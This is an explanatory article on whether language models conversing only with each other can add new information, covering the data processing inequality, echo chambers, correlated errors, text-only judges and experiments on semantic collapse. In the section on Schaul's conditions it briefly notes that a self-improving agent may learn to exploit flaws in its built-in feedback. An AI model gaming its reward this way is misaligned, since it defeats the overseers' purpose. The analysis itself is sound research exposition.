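# Language models that talk only to each other: new information, echo chambers and outside grounding

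## What it means for models to talk without outside grounding

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and people use it to answer questions, write software or draft documents. In recent years, researchers and companies have also connected these models so that they can debate a question, simulate a company or simply talk to each other. If nobody adds anything after the conversation starts, it is unclear whether the group can produce anything new. The answer depends largely on what counts as new and what the group has access to.

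### How models produce text and exchange it

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. After the phrase "The study found that", for example, a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and less to thousands of other tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied but less predictable and coherent.

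A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Anything else that influences the next token has to be in the context window, the text that the model can process at once. The weights can be well out of date by the time anyone uses them. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025, but its training data stopped in September 2024.

An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes the loop. At each step, the software gives the model the user's prompt, the latest observation from the environment and a summary of earlier steps. The model still works by predicting the next token, and its output usually contains a command, often a few lines of code. The software runs the command and adds the result to the next input. This is how the model uses search engines,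 code interpreters and memory, which is stored text that the software retrieves and puts back into the prompt.

A second agent can take the place of the search engine. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that spread between agents, and its experiments give each agent a tool named send_message. At the start, an automated prompt tells the agent that it is connected to another agent and should continue its task or find one to do. If the agent then produces a message without using any tool, the software sends it a standard request to continue. No person needs to be present, but the conversation still depends on a script to keep restarting it.

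Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, built something more like a group discussion. Three copies of a model take turns in random order, and a separate referee model classifies each utterance and routes it to the other agents. The classifications are never added to the conversation. Each agent's input is a fixed description of the setting, an assigned identity, the recent dialogue, and older passages from a memory that holds only past conversation.

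### Closed and open systems

This three-agent design is a clean example of a closed system: a group of models that receives nothing from outside after its starting prompt. An open system keeps receiving signals that it did not generate. To tell which one a given set-up is, it helps to go through everything that can influence a conversation:

- The weights, which carry whatever training put into them.
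- The opening prompt, including any documents in it.
- Random sampling, which enters at every token. This does add something that was not in the text, but a random draw is not about anything. It can push a conversation towards an unlikely word, and it cannot report the weather.
- Memory. A store of the agents' own past messages adds nothing from outside, whereas a database that somebody keeps updating does.
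- Tools, which range from a calculator to a web search.
- People who reply, correct or change the subject.

Weights, prompt and sampling are present in every conversation. The differences between set-ups come from memory, tools and people.

| Set-up | What arrives after the opening prompt | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Two chatbots left alone | Each other's messages | Closed |
| Several models debating a claim, with the relevant document in the opening prompt | Each other's answers | Closed, with evidence supplied once |
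| A team of coding agents with a test suite | Each other's messages, plus test results | Borderline |
| Research agents with web search and a human supervisor | Web pages and human replies | Open |

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) treats standard debate as closed, even though the models have evidence, because after the first round the agents are transforming each other's outputs. It contrasts this with protocols that bring the evidence back in as the discussion goes on. But if the software leaves the document in every agent's context, each round can draw on it again, and Shin's description of answers made only from earlier answers no longer fits.

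Writers also use "closed" in different ways. Barolo considers a single model closed until it can call outside functions. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the system has no inputs or outputs, and an outside observer can judge the agent's performance but cannot pass that judgement back in. Schaul's agents also learn, so their weights change inside the closed system, while the weights in the three-agent conversations stay fixed. Results about one arrangement do not necessarily apply to the other.

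### Grounding, and why a checker is a borderline case

Grounding here means access to a signal that depends on the state of the world and not only on text the models have written. (The philosophical symbol grounding problem, about how words get their meaning, is a separate question.) In Barolo's example, a model receives the question "What's the weather today in Vienna?" Without tools, the model can only invent a plausible answer or say that it cannot help. With a weather tool, it outputs a structured request containing the function's name and the city, the surrounding application runs the request, and an actual report goes into the context. The two answers might be identical, but the answer from the tool would have been different if the weather had been different. Any supposed source of grounding can be tested the same way, by asking whether its output would change if the facts did.

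Documents pass the test indirectly, because they record somebody's past contact with the world. They are only as good as that contact, so a web page that another model wrote without drawing on any source may record none. Environments respond to what an agent does. For example, a command fails because the file does not exist, or a laboratory instrument returns a measurement. Cameras and other sensors let a model perceive the world. People contribute what they have seen and heard, and they can also say that an answer is useless.

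Checkers are harder to classify as inside or outside the system. A checker is a program that decides by fixed rules whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker or a code test. In a thought experiment, Schaul puts one inside a closed system, which contains an agent that reads and writes mathematics, the proof checker Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a growing store of lemmas. The agent earns one point for each new proof that Lean accepts. Schaul imagines the system eventually proving the Riemann hypothesis without any outside input. The hypothesis is a famous statement about prime numbers that nobody had proved when Schaul wrote.

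A proof checker does not count as grounding by the weather test, because a valid proof stays valid whatever happens in Vienna. It gives a conversation an independent verdict but no facts about the world. Lean will not accept a proof just because twenty agents agree that it works. Code tests seem a little closer to grounding when a person wrote them, because they then reflect that person's knowledge of what the program is for. They lose most of this advantage if the agents write their own tests. Mathematics is also a favourable case, as Schaul admits. For most questions people ask in ordinary language, nobody has a checker of comparable quality.

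### Echo chambers without politics

In a conversation between models, an echo chamber forms when agents' statements return to them as apparent support, so that the agents become more confident or more alike without new evidence. The term usually refers to people on social media who cluster with others of the same political views, but here it doesn't require politics or a choice of like-minded company. For example, if one agent gives the wrong date for a battle and a second agent repeats it, the first agent's context now contains a message that agrees with it, and nothing in the text shows that the message is a repetition rather than a confirmation.

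Social scientists had already described the same mechanism in people. Shin cites as a precedent DeGroot's 1974 model, in which members of a group repeatedly average their opinions. Say three people guess a town's population at 10,000, 20,000 and 60,000, and each then adopts the average of all three guesses. They now all answer 30,000, and further averaging won't change that. They agree, although nobody has checked the real population. Shin also cites Banerjee's 1992 model of cascades, in which people who act one after another and see only what their predecessors did can rationally ignore their own private knowledge.

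Copies of one model are arguably in a worse position than the people in these examples. People usually start with some separate experience, though the group may fail to use it. Copies of a model share all their weights, so even their agreement in the first round is weak evidence that they are right.

### Three meanings of "new information"

A new fact is information about the world that was not in the models' training data or prompt, such as today's temperature in Vienna. A closed group of models can guess the temperature correctly, but it cannot tell which guess is correct.

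A derived result follows from what was already available, although nobody had worked it out. Shin illustrates a change of viewpoint with 84 × 25. Since 25 is 100/4, the problem becomes 8400/4, which is 2100. The question completely determines the answer, but someone who has not done the calculation does not have the answer, so in this everyday sense the calculation produces something new.

That something is surprisingly hard to define, and *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) explains why. On the standard account, the information in a statement *P* is −log Pr(*P*), so a less probable statement carries more information. But any valid inference can be rewritten as a single statement, "if these premises hold, then this conclusion holds", which is true in every possible world. Its probability is 1, so its information is −log 1, which is zero. By this measure all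 of mathematics is uninformative, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called a scandal. D'Agostino and Floridi instead connect information with effort. In their view, a deduction is informative when reaching the conclusion requires temporary assumptions that go beyond the premises, and the more such assumptions a system of logic allows, the more computation it needs.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reach a similar position from computer science. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules of the game alone. Classical measures of information imply that it learned next to nothing, because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out every good strategy from the rules. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer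 with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, computation alone can create information. Since no person or machine has unlimited computing power, it seems right to count derived results as new.

Variety is the range of ideas that a conversation covers, whether or not they are true. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two visible clusters, a larger one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. They found the river in 80.5% of answers and no second cluster. Other comparisons formed a long tail that included sculptors (18.4%),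 pickpockets (16.4%) and weavers (13.6%), and these percentages overlap because some answers made several comparisons. Among the 617 answers that used only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the answers did concentrate on one idea.

None of these metaphors is a discovery about time, and a group of models could produce a thousand of them without learning anything. Kong and colleagues likewise note of their own measurements that semantic diversity is not itself the production of knowledge. Information can also be new without being varied. If a thermometer shows four degrees every morning for a week, each reading is a new fact even though all seven are the same.

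Many disagreements about closed groups come from mixing these meanings. Schaul argues that a closed system can improve far beyond its initial knowledge, given good feedback and broad enough experience. Kong and colleagues report that closed conversations narrow. Shin uses the data processing inequality, a theorem about what is lost when messages are processed, to argue that closed debate cannot be expected to gain information about the evidence. All three could be right, because Schaul's clearest example concerns derived results, Kong and colleagues measured variety, and Shin's argument is about facts in a particular body of evidence. Franceschelli and Musolesi similarly say that opposite claims about whether AI is creative typically arise because the parties do not agree on what creativity means.

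### Lovelace's remark and Turing's question

The dispute is much older than language models. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Elsewhere in the notes she hoped that it would derive values that were too laborious for anyone to compute by hand. Later writers often quote her as flatly denying that machines can produce anything new, which is not quite fair to her.

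Turing (1950) answered the remark directly. He argued that people who think machines can never surprise anyone wrongly assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Anyone who assumes this will see no value in merely working out consequences, which is a practical version of the scandal of deduction.

Turing then compared a machine given an idea to a piano string struck by a hammer, which responds and then falls quiet. Turing also compared the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. In a pile below the critical size, the disturbance dies away, while in a large enough pile it keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, giving back on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, but that a smallish proportion turn a single idea into a whole theory. Turing asked, "Can a machine be made to be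 supercritical?" and admitted having no convincing argument either way.

Kong and colleagues examined this question for groups of language models. The comparison to a nuclear chain reaction suits a closed conversation because the opening prompt, like a single neutron, is the only outside input, and everything afterwards depends on how the models build on it. However, the comparison concerns only the number of ideas, not whether they are correct, so a conversation that turned one mistake into a hundred others would also be supercritical.

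## What a closed conversation can add in theory

The data processing inequality is a theorem about what happens to information as people or machines pass it on. Let *W* be a fact about the world, *X* a report of that fact, and *Y* anything that somebody makes from the report without checking the fact again. Then

I(*W*; *Y*) ≤ I(*W*; *X*)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The step from *X* to *Y* can be a summary, a translation, a brilliant argument or a partly random rewording. For a reader with unlimited time to think, none of these makes *Y* a better guide to *W* than *X* was.

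### Retelling one report and pooling several

Suppose the fact is whether a bridge is open, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Learning the answer for certain then provides one bit. If a witness is right with probability *a*, whichever the true answer is, the report carries 1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) bits. At 80% accuracy, this is 0.278 bits, much less than 80% of a bit, because the listener doesn't know which reports are wrong.

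Now a second agent passes the report on and reverses it 10% of the time. The listener hears the truth if both steps go right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or both go wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). Accuracy falls to 74%, and 0.173 bits of information remain. Another retelling with the same error rate lowers accuracy to 69.2% and leaves 0.109 bits. After ten retellings, accuracy is about 53%, barely better than chance.

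The inequality concerns averages, so a careless retelling can still help by luck. Here it corrects the witness in 2% of cases but spoils a correct report in 8%, and the listener can't tell which has happened. Conversations do not have to lose information, since a perfect copy loses nothing. The inequality only sets an upper limit, which holds only if *Y* depends on *W* through *X* alone. This arrangement is called a Markov chain and written *W* → *X* → *Y*. If the second agent also walks past the bridge, *Y* can depend on *W* directly, and the limit no longer applies.

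Suppose instead that three witnesses look at the bridge separately, each with 80% accuracy and independent errors. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The three reports together carry 0.594 bits, while the majority verdict carries 0.518. The verdict carries less because it doesn't distinguish a 3–0 vote, which is right 98.5% of the time, from a 2–1 vote, which is right only 80% of the time.

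This does not violate the inequality, because the group had all 0.594 bits before anyone spoke. Talking spreads that information among the witnesses, so each can go from 0.278 bits to 0.594, but it adds nothing to the group's total. If the three "witnesses" are instead three agents repeating one person's report, the majority is right 80% of the time and the total stays at 0.278 bits, however many more agents repeat it.

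What a closed conversation can add also depends on what the agents tell each other. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe one agent that knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If the agents exchange the types, they know at once whether the order is correct. If they exchange only their estimates of the probability that it is correct, each honestly reports 50%, and they learn nothing. In a larger version of this task with 60 test cases, combining the models' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the underlying specifications to a final model gave 60. The two Qwen models in the test had estimated their own probabilities perfectly, so the information was lost because of the message format.

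Combining agents' probabilities can be enough when their private observations are independent. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, three agents each saw a private sensor reading, which was 70% reliable, and an inspection result shared by all three. Combining their estimates correctly recovered the exact answer in all 32 possible cases. This required correcting for the shared inspection, which would otherwise have been counted three times, the kind of error that makes an echo chamber overconfident.

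Full independence and exact copying are extremes, and most groups of models are somewhere in between. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the middle ground. If each of *N* agents is right with probability *p*, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' being right, then the share of agents who are right has variance

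*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

If the agents' errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the share of correct votes shrinks to zero as the group grows, and the majority in a large group is almost always right if each agent's chance of being right, *p*, is above one half. If the errors have a positive correlation ρ, the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. By this measure, twenty agents with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise that above 3.3. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the vote itself. When errors are correlated, the majority's error rate does not vanish as the group grows, and with perfect correlation it equals the error rate of a single model.

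Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models having the same developer. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would presumably share some errors too, but shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

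*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a benchmark of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper presents as a sign that the group knows the answer. That seems too generous, because if 15 models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

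### Shin's theorem on closed debate

Shin applies the inequality to debates between models. Call the evidence that the agents receive at the start *E*, their first answers *O*₀, their answers after reading each other's *O*₁, and so on. Shin's theorem has four conditions:

- The same weights produce every step.
- The evidence arrives once, at the beginning.
- Each round depends only on the previous round's answers and the weights.
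- The procedure for combining answers treats all agents alike.

The debate is then a Markov chain, *E* → *O*₀ → *O*₁ → …, and the expected mutual information between the answers and the evidence cannot rise from one round to the next. This result depends mainly on the conditions on evidence and on dependence. Shin accepts that even if the debaters are different models, their answers cannot contain more information about *E* than the first round did.

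The limit is even lower for votes. A verdict chosen from *K* options carries at most log₂ *K* bits about the evidence, so a yes/no verdict carries at most one bit, however long the evidence is. Shin also states that a step always loses information when it merges different sets of answers into the same output. This is slightly too strong, because a summary that omits only the greetings can merge different transcripts without losing any information about the evidence.

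The companion theorem covers open systems. If each round keeps everything so far and adds a new passage that an agent wrote with direct access to the evidence, the information about *E* cannot fall, because nothing is removed. The same reasoning applies to a closed conversation whose software keeps the full transcript. There the information stays level, and it can fall only if the software drops old messages, summarises them or reduces them to a vote. Fresh access to the evidence makes a rise possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an agent can reread a document and notice nothing new.

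Shin also tested debates experimentally, using a score for evidential support that does not directly estimate mutual information. Shin notes that other researchers had derived a parallel result for accuracy. The mathematics is sound under its conditions, but it is much less clear how many real conversations meet them.

### How often the chain really holds

If the evidence stays in the prompt, the chain no longer holds, because round *t* + 1 depends on both *O*ₜ and *E*. The ceiling then rises from what the first answers contained to everything in the evidence. Shin says the theorem does not cover debates whose prompts repeat the evidence in every round.

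However, Shin also extends the argument to a single model that reasons at length before answering, arguing that each extra step compresses the evidence further. This looks wrong for the usual arrangement. A reasoning model normally computes each new token from both the original prompt and its own notes, so it can return to the evidence at any point. The argument would apply if the model worked only from its notes, as an agent might after its software replaces a long document with a summary.

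The models' weights also complicate matters because they contain a great deal of knowledge about the world. Imagine that two agents receive the abstract of one medical trial and debate whether a vitamin prevents colds. In the third round, one of them recalls a different trial from its training data. The transcript now contains more information about vitamins and colds than it did in the first round, but no more about the abstract, which is all that Shin's theorem covers. Mutual information is always measured with respect to something, so a debate can lose information about its evidence while getting closer to the truth. Shin explains accurate but poorly supported answers in roughly this way, saying that the models retrieve the verdict from what they learned in training and the debate changes only the justification.

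A closed group still cannot gain information that was in neither its models' weights nor the prompt. Recalling the trial added it to the transcript, but it was already in the weights. For the system as a whole, the source of the chain is everything that went into the weights and the prompt, and the inequality applies to that source without any special assumptions about the rounds of conversation.

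### Judges that can only read

A group might try to improve by having a judge accept good messages and reject bad ones. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this for judges that see only text. It studies teams that write lessons into a shared memory, where a rule decides which proposed lessons to keep. A self-contained rule can use only the transcript and random numbers, while a grounded rule can also use a signal from the environment, such as a test result.

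The proof relies on two environments in which the agents produce the same text with the same probabilities. Suppose a team of agents is learning to use a company's database, and they propose the lesson "dates here start with the day" as often as "dates here start with the month". The first lesson is correct at one company and the second at another, but nothing in the transcript shows which company it is.

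In the mathematical version, each environment has an error between 0 and 1. A correct lesson moves the error a fixed fraction κ of the way towards 0, and a wrong lesson moves it the same fraction of the way towards 1. With κ = 0.5 and a starting error of 0.2, accepting the lesson about days lowers the error to 0.1 at the first company and raises it to 0.6 at the second. Because the text is identical at both companies, the rule must treat them the same way, so every gain at one comes with a larger loss at the other.

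Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for every text-only rule, however much computing power and memory it uses. If the starting error is at most one half, the average final error in the worse of the two environments is never below the starting error. The safest text-only policy is therefore to accept no lessons. Accepting every lesson drives the error to one half in both environments. A rule with access to the actual error accepts only the helpful lessons and brings the error towards zero.

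This worst-case result depends on strong assumptions. Real transcripts usually contain clues, such as an error message that mentions a month 13. A judge may also know which date format is more common and so do better on average, though it will still fail at the company that uses the rarer one. Text is also enough when it contains everything needed to check that it is correct, as in Chen and colleagues' example of a fully checkable proof.

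Their experiments fit this more moderate interpretation. In *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which two players must coordinate, a text-only judge accepted 72.8% of helpful lessons and 34.5% of harmful ones, while a grounded rule accepted 85.4% and 6.2%. The final risk, a measure of how far the team was from good play, was 0.65 without lessons, 0.28 with the text-only judge and 0.14 with the grounded rule. The text-only judge was clearly useful there, although grounding halved the remaining risk.

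A second test was closer to the theorem. Agents had to discover hidden limits on how much they could usefully allocate, and the limits changed halfway through while the text already in memory stayed the same. The grounded rule detected the change in 1.2 rounds on average, while the text-only judge did not detect it within 20 rounds.

For models that judge other models, the theorem means that a more capable judge cannot make up for information it never receives. Real judges are also biased. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. If both models gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. The judge also underrated models better than itself, because it marked right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. This bias is particularly unhelpful in a closed group,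 because no member will reject an error that they all share.

### What computation can create

So far the theory has assumed an ideal reader, who instantly sees everything a text implies. Models do not, and this matters even for simple tasks. Chu and Shen gave a Qwen model a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compressed code and asked it to look up individual entries. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly when it could use 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 when it could use 32,768. The message was the same both times, and only the amount of computation changed.

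The same issue affects the comparison between groups and single models. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the data processing inequality to argue that one agent with the full context should do at least as well as several agents that pass messages. The single agent could write the same messages itself and make the same decision from them, so the best possible use of the messages can't beat the best possible use of the context.

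But a model does not use its context perfectly. It may overlook a fact in the middle of a long document, so a set of short messages might serve it better than the original. Tran and Kiela therefore limit their claim to cases where the systems do equal amounts of reasoning and use the context well. With 500 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, and a debate averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens the debate was ahead, 37.0% to 29.0%, though Tran and Kiela consider that budget too small for useful reasoning. *PACE* (2026) adds that groups can get around the limit when a task needs separate contexts, tools that run in parallel or isolated places to execute code. Some of these advantages come from making the context easier to read, and others, such as tool results, come from outside input.

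*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a particular observer can compute. Processing can increase this kind of information, which violates the usual data processing inequality. For example, someone with unlimited computing power might recover the forecast from an encrypted weather report by trying every key, so in Shannon's theory the encrypted file may already contain the forecast. Everyone else can't use the file until somebody decrypts it. Decryption gives them usable information about the weather without any new measurement.

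Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, separates learnable structure from noise. Take some data *X* and an observer with a time limit *T*. Among all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, find the program *P* that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the observer has the program. The epiplexity is the length of the best program. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to this observer. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either, because a tiny program describes it completely. A million coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program helps to predict them.

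Computation can create structure, but it can also create something indistinguishable from noise. Finzi and colleagues demonstrate this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, that update in steps according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates under three equally short rules. Rule 15 produced a simple pattern, which the models learned quickly. On rule 30 they made no progress. On rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, because the rule produces complicated patterns that a limited observer can partly understand.

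The data processing inequality still holds. The starting row fully determines the final row, so the final row cannot contain more information than the starting row about anything outside the automaton. Epiplexity instead measures how much program an observer with limited time should learn to predict the data. An observer with no time limit would not need to learn the patterns under rule 54, because it could run the rule directly. A limited observer can use those patterns to make predictions, but learning them gives it no new information about the world outside the automaton.

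Finzi and colleagues prove only that there is data whose epiplexity grows at least logarithmically with its length. This is a very modest guarantee, and the larger amounts come from their measurements. High epiplexity also does not mean that the structure is useful for a given task. A long invented mythology could have high epiplexity. The measure describes what an observer can learn from data, as a model does when it trains on a transcript, but agents conversing with fixed weights can carry their discoveries forward only in the context or in memory.

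Even so, this is a strong argument that a closed conversation can produce something new. A group of models could in principle combine two findings that were far apart in their training data and work out a consequence that nobody had written down.

### Schaul's conditions for continued improvement

A system that can derive something new once may not be able to keep doing so. Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can keep improving if three conditions hold. Its feedback must be informative and stay aligned with what an outside observer wants, its experience must cover a broad enough range, and it must have enough computing power and memory, which Schaul calls scale.

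Schaul treats scale as a temporary problem. The evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Fairly simple methods in that field have solved hard problems once they had enough computation. Faster computers alone do not make the other two conditions easier to meet.

Feedback is difficult because the observer cannot pass a judgement into the closed system. The system has to rely on a substitute that somebody built in beforehand, and the agent cannot correct this substitute but may learn to exploit its flaws. Schaul considers the usual candidates for language models and finds that none works. The standard training objective, predicting the next token, is grounded in real text but does not match what users want and cannot take a model beyond its data. Human preferences match what users want by definition, but collecting them means the system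 is no longer closed. A model trained to imitate those preferences can run inside a closed system, but it becomes unreliable as the agent's output moves away from the examples that people rated.

Coverage is hard because a self-improving agent produces its own experience. If it stops trying certain things, it will never learn about them. Good feedback does not prevent this, since a critic can reward a better answer only after the agent has produced it. Language models start with a very broad range of outputs, but Schaul warns that repeatedly learning from their own output may narrow that range or cause it to drift.

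*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a system with particularly weak feedback. One part wrote mathematics questions, another answered each question several times, and the most common answer counted as correct. The model trained on the results, and the cycle repeated for 15 rounds. Accuracy on separate questions with known answers peaked in round 4 and later declined. Agreement among the system's answers was apparently a good enough guide to truth at first, but not later. The experiment used a small model and one set of problems, so the timing may be quite different with other models or problems.

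Schaul proposes having agents play many "language games". Each game is a set of rules for an exchange, with a program that scores the players at the end. A reliable score is much easier to write for a narrow game than for good conversation in general, and playing many different games should keep the agents' experience broad. A "meta-critic" would decide which games are worth playing. It can judge a game after agents have played it for a while, which Schaul thinks needs less precision than judging every answer. That is plausible, but the meta-critic still needs a reliable way to judge games. Schaul concedes this problem for agents that invent their own games, where the choice of games has no well-defined score. The paper is a position paper and tests none of this.

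Even with better games, a closed system cannot learn to report today's weather, although Schaul's summary says that an agent meeting the conditions can master "any desired capability". Feedback that reliably rewarded correct weather reports would have to depend on the weather, so the system would no longer be closed. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a system can run with almost no human involvement and still be well grounded if something independent of the models constrains them, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker. The loop closes in a harmful way when the same family of models supplies the training targets, the evidence and the judgements.

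### Facts, derived results and variety

The data processing inequality and Shin's first theorem limit the new facts a closed conversation can add, and the companion theorem describes how renewed access to the evidence can add them. The result on text-only judges also concerns facts, because it is about identifying which of several plausible statements is true in the current environment.

Usable information and epiplexity are relevant to the results that a closed group of models derives. Schaul's feedback condition determines whether the group can recognise the good results and build on them.

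Only Schaul's coverage condition is directly about variety. The data processing inequality does not limit variety, because random sampling can keep producing different sentences indefinitely, even if most of them are about nothing in particular. No theorem here implies that a closed conversation must become less varied. If conversations between models do narrow, the cause must be how those particular models respond to each other, which only experiments can establish.

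## Three models left to talk for a thousand rounds

Kong and colleagues left groups of three language models to talk only to each other for 1,000 rounds, to test whether closed conversations narrow. In what they call semantic collapse, the models keep using new words but their text varies less and less in meaning, even though their weights stay fixed. Model collapse is a different problem, which occurs when developers train models on text that models wrote. The conversations did narrow, but less than the name suggests, and much of the lack of variety was there from the beginning.

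### A conversation with no subject

Each agent received a name, a list of the other agents and a very short description of its situation, which included the line "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." The prompt let it take any action it wanted, alone or with others, and set no topic or goal. In every round, each agent wrote a message of up to 200 tokens, and the agents that received it wrote reactions. Their memory held only their own past conversation.

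The five main models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. The three agents in each group were copies of the same model, and each model had three separate runs, for a total of 15 long conversations. Most of the later experiments, which changed one condition at a time, lasted 200 rounds and used the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Terra and Claude.

### How to measure a change of meaning

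Kong and colleagues joined up the text from every ten rounds and put it through an embedding model, a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers, in this case 3,072 of them. The list works like an arrow in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Passages about similar things get arrows that point in similar directions, even if they share few words. The cosine distance between two passages is

1 − cos θ

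where θ is the angle between their arrows. It is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, which usually means that the passages have little to do with each other. Kong and colleagues used it in two ways. They measured how far each ten-round passage was from the first ten rounds of the same conversation, and how far apart separate runs were at the same point.

These distances seem to track meaning. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated 200 pairs of passages for similarity without being shown the distances. Pairs with larger distances generally got lower ratings, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72.

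The Vendi score measures the variety within a set of passages, without comparing them to the opening. It is roughly the number of really different passages in the set. Ten copies of one passage score 1, ten unrelated passages score 10, and five copies each of two unrelated passages score 2. To calculate it, a program arranges the similarities between all pairs in a table and scales the table so that its eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how the passages group together, add up to 1. The score is then

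exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

With two equal groups, two eigenvalues are ½ and the rest are zero, so the score is exp(log 2) = 2. Dividing the score by the number of passages makes its maximum 1.

### New words, fewer subjects

The vocabulary kept growing. After 500 rounds, the average conversation contained 3,572 different words. In the last 200 rounds, the models still introduced 0.7 new words per 100, about twice as many as random draws from the same word frequencies would have produced.

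The meaning of the conversations changed little. The mean distance from the opening was 0.192, an angle of about 36 degrees, and it was no longer clearly changing in the second half of the conversations.

This alone doesn't show that the conversation narrowed. Distance from the opening starts at zero by definition, so it can only rise from there, and here it rose a little and levelled off. A group that spent 1,000 rounds working through one difficult subject would produce much the same result, while one that changed the subject once and then repeated a single sentence forever would score as more diverse.

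Measures that don't depend on the opening are more informative. Kong and colleagues drew samples of ten short snippets from the first and last thirds of each conversation. The normalised Vendi score fell from 0.716 to 0.696, a change of −0.020 (95% confidence interval −0.038 to −0.003). The fall is probably real but tiny, from the equivalent of 7.2 different snippets in every ten early on to 7.0 later.

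A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, gave a clearer result. The effective number of topics in a ten-round passage fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100. It fell in all 60 versions of the analysis, which varied the number of topics and the random starting point. This is the paper's best evidence that the conversation actually narrowed, because it doesn't depend on the embeddings or the opening passage.

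The models' conversations remained distinguishable from one another. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on short conversations, then used it to identify which of the five models had written each round of the long ones. It was right 97.4% of the time, and its accuracy did not fall as the conversations went on. This fits the model-specific attractors that Ko and Geiping describe in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

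### People on Reddit covered more ground

To compare the models with people, Kong and colleagues gave groups of three models six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and compared 20,000 tokens of each discussion. On average, the people's comments were 0.507 away from the start of the discussion, and the models' messages were 0.367 away. The people moved farther on all six questions. Both figures are well above 0.192, probably in part because each passage here was only 200 tokens long, and differences tend to average out in longer passages.

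The Vendi scores were even further apart. In sets of 20 passages, people produced the equivalent of 11.2 different passages and models produced 5.0. Between the early and late parts of the discussion, the score rose by about 0.5 for people and fell by about 0.3 for models, so most of the gap was already there in the first few thousand tokens. The word "collapse" suggests a large drop, but the models' diversity was low from the start.

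GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the four models compared, had the least variety, equivalent to 3.6 different passages, while DeepSeek-V3 had 6.6. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for groups that generate ideas, where stronger and more heavily aligned models brought diminishing gains in diversity. Better models alone may not solve this problem.

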